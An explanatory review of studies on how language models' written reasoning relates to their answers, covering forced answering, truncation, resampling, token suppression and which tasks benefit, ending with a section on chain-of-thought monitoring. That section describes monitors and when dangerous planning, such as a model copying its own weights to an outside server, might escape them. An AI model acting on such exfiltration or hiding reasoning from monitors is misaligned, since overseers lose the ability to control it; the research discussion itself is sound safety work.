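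In the real data, the largest rise was usually much larger than the others. For GPT-OSS 20B, it was typically 4.6 times as large as the second largest in the same trace. After the commitment point, confidence stayed above the threshold in every trace. Where that point fell depended more on the model than on the task. Gemma 4 26B reached it after 13 to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and GPT-OSS 20B after 43 to 68%.

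Scalena and colleagues kept only traces in which reasoning helped. They dropped every question the model answered correctly without reasoning, every trace in which reasoning raised the confidence by less than 0.5, and traces in which two different answers began with the same token. The results therefore show where the answer appears in reasoning that helps, but not how often reasoning helps. For many of the questions they left out, the model's answer was probably fixed before the first sentence of reasoning.

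A large rise in confidence at one sentence also doesn't mean that this sentence contributed most to the answer. In the egg example, the first sentence works out that there are 72 eggs and raises the confidence by only 0.10. The large rise comes at the fourth sentence, which needs the 72. In a chain of dependent steps, confidence can stay low until the last one, even if every step is necessary.

### What follows the commitment point

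Scalena and colleagues changed numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning on the 2025 AIME, either before or after the commitment point, by up to 5 in either direction. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the point, the model kept its answer in 61% of cases, compared with 95% when they changed the same share after it. When they changed 50%, the model kept its answer in 27% and 72% of cases, respectively.

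The comparison somewhat favors the earlier text. When the researchers changed text before the commitment point, they deleted everything after it, so the model had no second copy of any result. When they changed text after that point, they left the earlier text intact. Even so, at the higher rate, changing only the later text altered 28% of the answers, so the model does read that text.

A practical test is to stop the reasoning at the commitment point, when the model's guess becomes final, and count the errors. The team trained a probe on the model's activations to detect that point. According to the paper's abstract, stopping there shortens the reasoning by up to 55% with negligible loss of accuracy. That figure is the highest median saving for any combination of model and dataset. Two combinations reach it, and one of them is Gemma 4 26B on MATH-500, where the probe fired too early in 16%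 of traces and never fired in a quarter of the traces where it should have.

The accuracy figures for GPT-OSS 20B are more modest, and the loss depends a lot on the task and on how strict the stopping rule is. On MATH-500, the model kept 89% of its accuracy when the probe cut 39% of the tokens. Requiring the same probe result five times in a row before stopping kept 98% of the accuracy and saved 26% of the tokens. On ZebraLogic, stopping early saved only 6% of the tokens, yet accuracy fell from 97% to 86%.

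### How often the answer switches

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, tracked the forced answer rather than the model's confidence in it, and looked for the last sentence at which the answer changed. The answer often flips for a sentence or two and then flips back. A multiple-choice answer might go from C to B and back to C, and only later settle on D. They therefore smoothed the sequence first, counting a new answer only once it had lasted several sentences.

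Qwen3-4B changed its answer on 32% of queries and wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. The averages cover four very different kinds of task.

| Task | Queries where the answer switched | Tokens after the last switch |
|---|---|---|
| Math with numeric answers | 76% | 1,193 |
| Writing a search query | 37% | 107 |
| Multiple choice | 33% | 867 |
| Choosing a software tool | 1% | 856 |

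The answer usually switched on math but almost never on tool selection, which largely explains the headline figure of 32%. Smoothing also raises some of the token counts. Without it, the math figure falls to 847, because a brief flip late in the reasoning then counts as a switch. Even so, 43% of the reasoning tokens on math came after the last switch. On three harder benchmarks, including the 2026 AIME, the share was 32 to 67%. Using a probe to stop Qwen3-4B early saved about 500 tokens per query and lowered accuracy by less than 2%.

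### Does the text show when the answer forms?

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared models' internal states with their text at each reasoning step, using nine open-weight models and seven benchmarks. They used the logit lens to estimate the probability a model internally assigned to the correct answer, and counted the model as committed when that probability exceeded 0.3. They then checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text so far. Alignment is the share of steps at which these two signals agree. If a model commits internally at step 3 of 10 but first writes the answer at step 7, the signals disagree at steps 3 to 6 and alignment is 60%.

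The average was 61.9%, ranging from 4% to 92% across models and benchmarks. This measure is rough because two signals that switched on and off at random would agree about half the time. A search for the answer's text can also succeed too early, for example when the number first appears as an intermediate result.

Li and colleagues classify about 58% of the mismatches as confabulated steps, in which the text continues but the internal probability of the answer hardly changes. They ran two tests of whether the model needs these steps, both using reasoning that contained no other type of mismatch.

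In the truncation test, the researchers cut the reasoning at a confabulated step, made the model answer, and compared its accuracy with cuts elsewhere in the same reasoning. Accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher than with a cut at a random step, and 2.8 points higher than with a cut one or two steps away. But for each trace they had picked the confabulated step with the highest internal probability of the correct answer, so a cut there should do well whether or not the later text matters. The advantage over nearby cuts also varied by task. It was about 8 points on two sets of logic problems, but there was no difference on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, and the cut may have done harm on PrOntoQA, a test of formal deduction.

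In a more informative variant of this test, the team took 73 cases in which the internal probability of the answer changed sharply and cut the reasoning just before or just after the change. Relative to a nearby cut, accuracy was 16 points higher after the change than before it. This agrees with the sudden rises in Scalena and colleagues' curves, although the sample is small.

In the donor-text test, they replaced one confabulated step with text of the same length from a different problem and left the rest of the reasoning intact. Accuracy changed by only 0.2 points, well within chance. Replacing a nearby step or a random one lowered it by about 2 points. The difference supports their reading, but a loss of 2 points is small. The models didn't need almost any single step when the rest was intact, either because the step was redundant or because later text repeated its result. PrOntoQA was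 again the exception, where replacing a confabulated step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points.

### The last line of a worked solution

A model that can copy its answer from the text hardly needs the steps that led to it. *The Last Word Often Wins* argues that this copying has misled researchers about which positions in the reasoning matter. The paper's basic experiment replaces the first, middle or last third of a complete worked solution with false statements, gives the altered solution to a model, and measures the model's accuracy.

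Qwen 2.5-3B got 97% of a set of GSM8K problems right when given an intact solution. It got 98% right with a false first third, 97% with a false middle third and 21% with a false last third. The last third included a final line such as "The answer is 24", which was altered too. With that line removed and all the reasoning kept, a false last third lowered accuracy by 4 points instead of 76, so the large drop does not show that the late steps matter most. A false middle third now caused the largest loss, 6.3 points.

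A second experiment varied the reasoning and the last line separately. The table shows how often Qwen 2.5-3B gave the correct answer.

| | Correct last line | Wrong last line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| False reasoning | 95% | 2% |

The quality of the reasoning made little difference when the last line was correct. When the last line was wrong, correct reasoning helped a good deal, but the model still followed the wrong line more than half the time. Qwen3-8B showed almost the same pattern. The smaller model often didn't need the last line. It solved 58% of another set of problems from the reasoning alone, compared with 6% from the question alone.

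Further controls address other explanations:

- Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong answer in 59% of cases when it came last, but in only 2% when it stood in a header before the question. The position matters, not just the presence of a wrong answer.
- When Qwen 2.5-3B read solutions it had written itself, it followed a wrong last line in 69% of cases, about as often as with solutions from the dataset (63%).
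- On 60 synthetic problems whose solutions have no answer line, the pattern reversed. False statements in the first third cut the accuracy of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, from 80% to 3%, while false statements in the last third cut it only to 70%.

Removing the line sometimes lowered accuracy even when the reasoning was intact. Qwen 2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 61% to 27%, so a comparison over all problems is unreliable for that model. On the 76 problems it solved both with and without the line, a false last third lowered accuracy by 97 points with the line and 11 points without it.

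The paper covers open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and the effect almost disappears in the largest. With the same wording, the Qwen 2.5 models followed a wrong last line in 59% of cases at 7 billion parameters, 6% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion. A more emphatic wrong line raised the 7-billion model's rate to 100%. Without that line, the 32-billion model solved every problem when its reasoning was intact, and false statements in any third of the reasoning lowered its accuracy by at most 2 points. Larger models may therefore avoid this problem, but we then learn little from such a test about which part of the reasoning they use.

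The paper presents its basic experiment as a replication of Lanham and colleagues' method, but in their mistake test the model itself wrote everything after the planted mistake, so there was no old answer line to copy. The objection about copying applies to tests of direct effects, which leave the later text unchanged. A claim that late steps matter most is unsupported if its evidence comes from small models given altered solutions with an answer line. Nikankin and colleagues avoided the problem by deleting every sentence that stated the answer.

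The commitment point still supports a narrower claim. Forced answering removes the text after the cut, including any last line, so that line can't cause the rise. But the sentence at the commitment point may state the answer, as "63 are left" does, and the model can copy it from there at every later cut. A flat curve after that point therefore shows that the answer is available in the text or inside the model, but not that the model reached it without the earlier steps.

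### Letting the model write the replacement

Planted errors, text from other problems and forced stops all put the model in situations it would rarely create itself. Wang and Reid found that a careful rewording can do the same. Resampling avoids this because the model writes the replacement.

In one problem from Bogdan and colleagues' *Thought Anchors*, a model must find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 5 × 4 = 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. The model starts by multiplying by four, then writes that it could convert the number to decimal instead, which leads it to 19.

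Suppose 90% of runs reach 19 when the sentence about converting to decimal stays, but 40% do when the experimenter removes it and the model writes something with a different meaning. The total effect of the sentence is then 50 percentage points. If the experimenter instead removes a later sentence that multiplies two numbers, the model will probably do the same multiplication in other words and still reach 19, because the sentence about converting to decimal is still in the text.

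This fits Bogdan and colleagues' main result, that the sentences with the largest total effects typically set out a plan or went back on an earlier idea. Sentences that carried out a calculation or recalled a fact mattered less, although they make up much of the text. Under forced answering, calculations tend to appear more important, because the model's confidence rises when a calculation produces the answer. The plan determines which calculations the model will do, and the calculation makes the answer available to copy. Both can be necessary, so which step is most important depends on what the experimenter does with the later text.

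*Thought Branches*, a 2025 follow-up by Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, compared resampling with edits the model had not written. In decision-making tasks, the edits had small and unstable effects, while selecting among the model's own continuations had larger ones. A weak effect from an edited sentence may therefore reflect the model's reaction to text it didn't write, so it is poor evidence that the thought is unimportant. The study also kept resampling whenever a deleted thought came back later in the text. Important planning statements often did come back, and keeping them out had a large effect that a single deletion would have underestimated.

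Resampling takes about 100 runs for each sentence, so studies that use it cover few problems. It also can't show what the model would have answered at a given point in the reasoning, and forced answering is still better for that.

### Taking away "wait"

Reasoning models often write "wait", "hmm" or "alternatively" when they check a result or change their approach. A simple way to suppress these words is to lower their scores before the software picks the next token. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) suppressed 17 words this way, including "but", "maybe" and "check". The table shows the effect on three open-weight reasoning models.

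| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% | 73.3% → 71.3% | 66.7% → 68.0% | 16–31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0% | 70.0% → 69.3% | 59.3% → 62.7% | 23–28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% | 81.3% → 83.3% | 66.7% → 64.4% | 13–16% |

On exams as short as the AIME, changes of two or three points are probably noise, even with five runs per problem. On image questions, accuracy fell for both models tested, by up to 7 points.

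Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, found much the same in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Penalizing such words shortened responses on MATH-500 by about 1,000 tokens, with similar accuracy at every level of difficulty. Part of the explanation is that one such word makes more of them likely. When the team inserted one "wait" into responses that had none, the probability of another rose about 100-fold over the next 20 positions. The model could get stuck in a loop of checks and run out of tokens before it answered. With fewer loops, the model loses fewer answers this way, which could offset some harm from losing useful checks.

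These experiments show that models can do without the words, but not that checking is unnecessary. In one example, Qwen3-32B still identified one root of an equation as invalid and discarded it when the words were banned.

In another study, *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) found that suppressing words linked to wrong solutions made models less accurate. These words began paragraphs more often in wrong solutions than in right ones. For R1-32B, a Qwen model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, "wait" had an average probability of 26% at the start of a paragraph in wrong solutions and 15% in right ones. With the words suppressed, average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 81.0% to 77.3% for R1-32B and from 74.7% to 70.1% for QwQ-32B.

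The results conflict less than they seem to. In QwQ-32B, Hwang and colleagues suppressed words including "the", "in" and "if" but not "wait", so the drop in performance is not evidence about "wait". In R1-32B they did suppress "wait", but also "in" and "if", and a model may well write worse without such common words. The drop does show that a word can be more common in wrong solutions without causing the errors, as when a hard problem produces both the error and the hesitation.

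Hwang and colleagues also sorted each "wait" by its position relative to the sharpest rise in the probability of the correct answer. "Wait" tends to introduce a new idea before the rise and a check of the result after it. They compared R1-32B, which learned from about 800,000 examples, with s1.1-32B, which learned from about 1,000. The s1.1-32B model wrote "wait" about 1.5 times as often before the rise, but a large gain in probability was only about a quarter as likely to follow. It had apparently learned to write the word without learning when it helps. The researchers point out that this evidence is correlational. Testing what a particular "wait" does would require removing it and resampling.

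### Is a check useless if it finds nothing?

The text after the commitment point often contains checks, and the tests above mostly show that this text leaves the answer unchanged. But researchers locate the commitment point by looking back for the last change in the answer, so any check after it must have left the answer unchanged. Suppose a model reaches 81, checks it, finds a mistake and changes its answer to 63. The commitment point then comes after the check, and 81 counts as an intermediate guess. If the check had confirmed 81, it would have come after the commitment point and looked redundant.

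In a good proportion of GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning traces on MATH-500, the model made at least one confident intermediate guess (average probability 0.69) that it later revised. Separate attempts at the same problem often included the same intermediate guesses, so these are probably real candidate answers rather than random flips.

A check can be worthwhile even if it rarely changes anything. Let q be the share of answers that are wrong before the check, d the share of those that the check corrects, and f the share of right answers that it spoils. The gain in accuracy is then

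q × d − (1 − q) × f

If 10% of the answers are wrong, and the check corrects half of them and spoils 1% of the right ones, accuracy rises by 5 − 0.9 = 4.1 percentage points, even though the check leaves 94% of answers unchanged. A check can also spoil more answers than it corrects. Han and colleagues found that cutting the reasoning short turned some wrong answers into right ones, so later steps sometimes do harm.

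Scalena and colleagues warn against calling the later steps useless, since they might adjust the model's confidence or help it with follow-up questions. An experimenter could test whether these steps work as checks by putting a wrong answer at the commitment point and letting the model continue. The number-changing test was similar, but it forced an answer at once, so the model had no chance to catch the change. In Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal's study, models could continue after a planted error, and the stronger ones often caught it. If the steps after the commitment point also catch errors, they work as checks, even though they change nothing when the answer is already right.

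## On which tasks does written reasoning matter most?

Reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on competition math by about 45 points, but it raised an older model's accuracy on LogiQA by only one point. To find out how much the task contributes to such differences, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (*To CoT or not to CoT?*, 2024) searched 4,642 papers from three conferences. They found 1,218 comparisons of CoT with immediate answers, spread across 110 papers. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on math and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.1% without reasoning and 56.8% with it.

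Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets gave similar results. Gains from chain-of-thought reached 66.9 points on GSM8K but were close to zero on most commonsense and reading tasks. On MMLU, up to 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output. Because the sign could appear in the output alone, this split partly reflects how the model approached each question, but it does show that the gain was concentrated where the model calculated.

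Gains on knowledge, commonsense and informal reasoning tasks were small, but 59 of 182 comparisons showed a gain that passed a strict significance test. Of these gains, 26 were on MMLU and its harder version, where math questions account for most of the benefit.

### The same tasks with a newer model

The models in that study mostly reasoned because they were prompted to. For comparison, *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length, on 12 tasks with its thinking mode off and on. The last column of the table, calculated from the paper's figures, gives the share of the model's errors that disappeared with reasoning.

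| Task | Chance | No CoT | CoT | Uplift | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum of non-adjacent numbers in a list | 10% | 8.4% | 94.7% | +86.3 | 94% |
| MATH | 20% | 39.3% | 97.7% | +58.4 | 96% |
| Is there a path between two points? | 50% | 45.4% | 96.6% | +51.2 | 94% |
| GSM8K | 20% | 49.0% | 97.9% | +48.9 | 96% |
| AIME 2025 | 20% | 33.3% | 76.7% | +43.4 | 65% |
| ZebraLogic puzzles | 17% | 50.6% | 90.2% | +39.6 | 80% |
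| Parity: does a digit occur an even number of times? | 50% | 46.8% | 80.9% | +34.1 | 64% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 20% | 42.6% | 63.8% | +21.2 | 37% |
| MMLU | 25% | 78.8% | 91.4% | +12.6 | 59% |
| MuSR (puzzles set in long stories) | 20% | 55.8% | 65.5% | +9.7 | 22% |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 77.6% | 82.3% | +4.7 | 21% |
| QuALITY (questions about a text) | 25% | 92.6% | 97.3% | +4.7 | 64% |

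The seven largest uplifts are all on math, algorithms or logic puzzles, which is consistent with the 2024 study. But the other tasks now gain 5 to 21 points, compared with 0.7 points in the older papers. Some of the science questions also require calculation, so part of their gain may have the same source as the gain on math.

Percentage points also understate the benefit where a model is already accurate. Reasoning adds only 4.7 points on QuALITY, but it removes almost two-thirds of the errors. The math uplifts are probably also too low, because Xu and colleagues made the math problems multiple-choice, so a model that cannot solve a problem can still guess the answer.

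### Setting up a problem and computing the answer

Solving a math word problem requires working out what to calculate and then calculating it. In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested these two skills separately in seven Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used problems from GSM8K and from SVAMP, a set of one-step problems, some of which contain irrelevant numbers.

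In one problem, Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. Depending on the version, the model had to give the final amount, write the expression without computing it, or compute a given expression. A fourth version used letters instead of numbers. The table gives the average gain from CoT for four of the models, which have 7 to 32 billion parameters.

| Task | Correct answer | Gain from CoT (points) |
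|---|---|---|
| Solve the word problem | 10 | 62.8 |
| Compute a given expression | 10 | 58.7 |
| Write the expression with numbers | 12 × (50/60) | 17.6 |
| Write the expression with letters | x × (y/60) | 6.7 |

Reasoning therefore helped mainly with the calculation. The gain on expressions with letters was small even though the models got many of them wrong. Llama-3 8B got 45.7% right and Qwen2.5-32B got 76.8%.

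The comparison is somewhat uneven. Even without CoT, a model that writes the expression (x × z + z + z/y + 9)/3 can build each part on the parts before it, while a model that must state a final number has only a few tokens. This may be why further reasoning adds so little to the expression task.

Sprague and colleagues tested whether writing the expression is enough. Their models first wrote a solution plan, which for math problems was a short Python program. The models then either answered immediately or worked through the program in writing. On many datasets, answering immediately after the plan did not produce most of the gain from CoT, so the models also needed to write out the calculation to get most of it. Running the program in a Python interpreter usually worked better than having the model work through it. These results support Cheng and colleagues' conclusion with a different method.

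Cheng and colleagues also used activation patching to look for the two stages inside a single forward pass. They ran Llama-3 8B on simple problems with one or two operations and examined the last token of the prompt. Information about the operation, such as addition or subtraction, arrived there around layers 13 and 14. The numbers followed at layers 15 and 16, and the calculation began at about layer 18.

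To test whether the model used this information, the researchers took the residual stream from a problem whose answer was x − y and copied it, one layer at a time, into a run on a problem whose answer was 5 + 3 = 8. Copying at layer 13 or later made the answer 2 more likely, and at layer 15, 2 was more likely than 8. The model had applied the first problem's subtraction to the second problem's numbers, computing 5 − 3. The effect was almost the same when the two problems had quite different wording.

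So this model can set up and solve an easy problem without writing anything. The patching does not show that it can do the same for GSM8K problems, which take two to eight steps. How hard a calculation is also depends on the model, since Opus 4.5 solved nearly half of Greenblatt's random arithmetic problems without reasoning.

### Easy exam questions and hard ones

If a model can answer a question without reasoning, its answer may be fixed long before it finishes writing. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested this on two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. The questions came from a corrected version of MMLU and from GPQA-Diamond. At many points in each reasoning trace, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

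- A probe, trained to weigh some positions more than others, read the model's activations up to that point.
- Forced answering made the model choose an option immediately.
- A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and judged which answer the first model was heading for, or replied "N/A" if the text gave no sign.

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate almost from the start, while the reader reached similar accuracy only later. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces (41%), the probe's confidence was at least 90% from the first step onward. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together as the reasoning went on.

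Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" if the model keeps deliberating in the text after it has internally settled on an answer. Their score compares how quickly two methods, one of which reads the text, gain accuracy as the text progresses. The score is near zero when both improve at the same rate, and larger when the text-reading method improves while the other has little left to gain.

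| Model | Comparison | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Probe and reader | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Forced answer and reader | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Probe and reader | 0.435 | 0.227 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Forced answer and reader | 0.334 | 0.185 |

The contrast between the datasets is very strong for DeepSeek-R1 but much weaker for GPT-OSS, whose score on GPQA-Diamond is still about half its score on MMLU. Part of the gap on MMLU comes from the reader's instructions, which were to reply "N/A" when in doubt. The instructions were the same for both datasets, so they cannot explain the difference between them. The probe was trained on MMLU and may work less well on GPQA-Diamond, but this cannot explain the difference either, because forced answering needs no training and gives the same result.

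The probe's confidence could also determine when to stop the reasoning. On MMLU, stopping DeepSeek-R1 at 95% confidence saved 68% of tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% saved half the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. So even on hard questions, where the answer forms during the reasoning, much of the later text hardly affects the answer.

Boppana and colleagues also counted the steps at which DeepSeek-R1 went back on an earlier idea or stated a new insight. According to their abstract, these steps appear "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in the probe's prediction, but the counts show a weaker pattern. On MMLU, such steps made up 2.0% of steps in the traces with constant high confidence and 4.5% in the others.

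### Is it the difficulty or the subject?

MMLU and GPQA-Diamond differ in subject as well as difficulty. MMLU includes law and history, where many questions require only recall, while GPQA-Diamond covers biology, physics and chemistry. Comparing the two benchmarks therefore cannot show whether subject or difficulty affects how much written reasoning matters.

Boppana and colleagues held the subject constant by giving the same MMLU questions to smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. A question that is easy for a model with 671 billion parameters may be hard for one with 1.5 billion. For the smallest model, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. For the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, it started higher but rose only late. For DeepSeek-R1 itself, the probe was accurate very early.

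How difficult a task is for the model therefore matters even when the subject is the same. This agrees with Lanham and colleagues' results for larger models and easier sums. However, the three middle-sized models gave similar results despite their different sizes, and some of the probes for the smaller models trained poorly. The smaller models also learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's text, which may have affected when their answers formed.

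The type of task also matters. Xu and colleagues trained a probe to read Qwen3-32B's final answer from its activations during the reasoning. In the parity task, the probe gave the right answer a probability of only 0.51 after the model had checked the next-to-last digit, and 0.94 after it had checked the last. The last digit was already in the prompt, so the model could have worked out the answer one step earlier, but it apparently did not.

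Parity is an extreme case because a partial count gives no information about the result. On CommonsenseQA and MMLU, the probe found a rough signal of the answer in the first few tokens. But on almost every task, this signal was less accurate than the model's answer with thinking turned off. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early signal is a kind of first impression, not the result of a finished plan. Other tests also suggested planning only a short way ahead. In a smaller model they had trained on these tasks, a probe could often predict the next two tokens but was less accurate for later ones.

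In a further experiment, the team turned thinking off whenever the early signal was strong. Qwen3-32B skipped its reasoning on 16% of CommonsenseQA questions, 12% of MMLU questions and 1% of GPQA questions, but on no parity or math problems. The reasoning was almost entirely unnecessary for the skipped questions, which made up only 2.8% of the total. Skipping it lowered average accuracy over the 12 tasks by 0.03 points, a loss of about one correct answer per hundred questions skipped.

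### Questions that chain facts together

A model can usually recall a single fact without written reasoning, but recalling one fact in order to look up another is much harder. To answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?", the model must recall that John Lennon performed the song and then that his spouse was Yoko Ono.

Testing models fairly on such questions is hard because a model may have seen the first and last items together in training. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of a question about the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "United States" just because that name often appears near hers. The researchers therefore excluded questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training.

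In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided the problem by inventing the facts. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The models learned the individual facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out their reasoning. When they had to name the birthplace of Russ's spouse without writing any reasoning first, they did no better than chance.

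One possible reason is that the model stores the first fact in a higher layer than the second, so it retrieves the name "Hay" too late to look up Hay's birthplace in the same pass. Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to store the first kind of fact in lower layers than the second, but it still failed to combine them in one pass. They suspect that the model's internal representation of "Hay" as an answer doesn't work as the input to another lookup. Writing the name would solve both problems, because the next pass would take it as input.

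Llama 3 8B did answer some questions correctly when both facts had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt. It also succeeded on about 20% of questions when only the first fact was invented, for example when it learned a fictional person's favorite programming language and had to name the language's creator. The model could recall about 65% of the real facts on their own, so it correctly answered roughly a third of the questions it had the knowledge to answer.

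Newer models do better on multi-step questions without written reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (January 2026), Greenblatt tested models on questions that combine real facts that rarely occur together. One two-step question was who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year found by adding the atomic number of technetium to 1900. The table shows the effect of using a count to 300 as filler.

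| Model | Two steps, no filler | Two steps, filler | Three steps, no filler | Three steps, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

Without written reasoning, every model was at or near chance on four-step questions. With it, Opus 4.5 answered 96.8% of the whole question set correctly. If Gemini 3 Pro did equally well, written reasoning would add about 51 points to its accuracy on two-step questions and 79 on three-step ones. Filler would then provide roughly 28% and 20% of those gains, compared with 13% for Opus 4.5 on competition math.

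The Gemini results are less certain than the others because Gemini's reasoning cannot be turned off. Greenblatt counted any reply with visible reasoning as wrong and estimated a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the scores.

Two further tests help show why chains are difficult. When a question asked for the sum of two facts, which a model can look up in parallel, Opus 4.5 was right 85.7% of the time with repeats of the problem. When it needed one more lookup, to name the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, it was right only 7.3% of the time. But when the prompt contained tables of all the facts needed, Opus 4.5 correctly answered every two- and three-step question with repeats, and more than 75% of four-step ones. Retrieving facts in sequence from the model's own weights therefore seems to be much harder than following the same chain through text.

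### Tasks on which reasoning does harm

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested whether CoT hurts models on six kinds of tasks where psychologists had found that deliberation makes people perform worse. CoT lowered accuracy on three of them: learning statistical patterns from examples, recognizing images, and classifying items by a rule with exceptions. In all three, a verbal description may omit or distort what matters, such as a detail of a face that is hard to put into words.

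Later tests found other tasks on which reasoning can hurt. In *BrainBench* (2026), a set of commonsense questions, extended thinking helped with social intentions, where the literal reading of a question is misleading. It hurt on some trick questions about wording and on simple physics, because models sometimes abandoned a correct first answer. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that models failed more often when they reasoned longer on theory-of-mind tasks, which require working out what other people believe. Hard questions could cause both the longer reasoning and the failures, but limiting the number of thinking tokens also reduced the failures, so some of the harm probably comes from the reasoning itself.

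The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises with the length of the reasoning and then falls. Qwen3-32B did no worse with thinking on in any of Xu and colleagues' 12 tasks, so reasoning seems to lower accuracy on whole benchmarks less often than on particular kinds of question. When reasoning does lower accuracy, the drop is also evidence that it affects the answer.

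### Results by type of task

The table combines these results with those of the earlier experiments. The accuracy figures for Qwen3-32B are from Xu and colleagues, and those for chained facts are from Greenblatt. Most rows combine different models, so small differences between rows mean little. An empty cell means none of the studies discussed here measured the effect.

| Type of task | Effect of removing the reasoning | Effect of filler | When the answer is fixed |
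|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic puzzles | −34 to −86 points (Qwen3-32B) | | Parity: after the last digit (Qwen3-32B) |
| Competition math | −45 points (Opus 4.5) | +6 points (Opus 4.5) | By halfway for about three-quarters of correct answers (7-billion-parameter model) |
| Grade-school word problems | −49 points (Qwen3-32B) | None (LaMDA); about +10 points (GPT-4) | During the reasoning (Qwen 2.5-3B) |
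| Arithmetic expressions | −59 points (average of four models) | +11 to +12 points (Opus 4.5) | |
| Systems of equations | | +30 points (DeepSeek V3) | |
| Logic puzzles | −40 points (Qwen3-32B) | | Late: stopping early saved 6% of tokens and cost 11 points (GPT-OSS 20B) |
| Two chained facts | About −51 points (Opus 4.5 with reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro without) | +14 points (Gemini 3 Pro, Opus 4) | |
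| Three chained facts | About −79 points (same two models) | +16 points (Gemini 3 Pro); +2 points (Opus 4) | |
| Graduate science | −21 points (Qwen3-32B) | | During the reasoning (DeepSeek-R1) |
| General exam questions | −13 points (Qwen3-32B) | | Often at the start (DeepSeek-R1) |
| Commonsense questions | −5 points (Qwen3-32B) | +8 points, after training with pause tokens (1-billion-parameter model) | Rough signal at the start (Qwen3-32B) |
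| Spotting anachronisms | 2–14% of correct answers change (five small models) | | Mostly before the first word (same models) |
| Choosing a software tool | | | At the start for 99% of queries (Qwen3-4B) |
| Statistical patterns, image recognition, rules with exceptions | Accuracy rises | | |

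## What do these results mean for monitoring a model through its reasoning?

Developers can run a monitor, an automated system that reads a model's chain of thought and flags signs of misbehavior. Written reasoning helps most on tasks with many dependent steps, and Korbak and colleagues argue from this that if a model can't plan something dangerous without writing, the monitor will have some of its reasoning to read.

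### The argument from necessity

Korbak and colleagues argue that the most severe harms, such as a model copying its own weights to an outside server, require planning that needs working memory. In a standard transformer, a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through written tokens. Models learn from human text, so they tend to use words in their ordinary senses. People should therefore be able to read dangerous planning in those tokens.

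The paper distinguishes this necessity from propensity, a model's tendency to write out reasoning even when it does not need to. A monitor can benefit from this tendency, but the architecture does not require it.

The argument rests on several premises, and each kind of experiment tests a different one.

| Premise | What tests it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm takes extended reasoning | No-CoT tests on dangerous tasks | Open, since most tests use exam questions and puzzles |
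| Extended reasoning does not fit into unwritten computation | No-CoT condition, filler | True of many hard tasks, but the limit is rising |
| The model uses what the text says | Altering, cutting, resampling | Often true on hard problems, often false on easy ones |
| People and the model read the text in the same sense | Paraphrasing, swapped reasoning | Usually true of ordinary models, but training can break the link |
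| The text contains what a monitor needs | Hints, monitor verdicts checked against known facts | Mixed |

The premise about severe harm has the least support. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether it holds, and expect that some dangerous actions will need little reasoning as people trust AI systems with more high-stakes tasks. For example, an agent that approves changes to a power grid's software could do damage with a one-word answer. To address this gap, Schulz (2025) proposes a safety case in which a developer would show that the model lacks dangerous capabilities without its chain of thought, and then that monitoring would detect any that the chain of thought adds.

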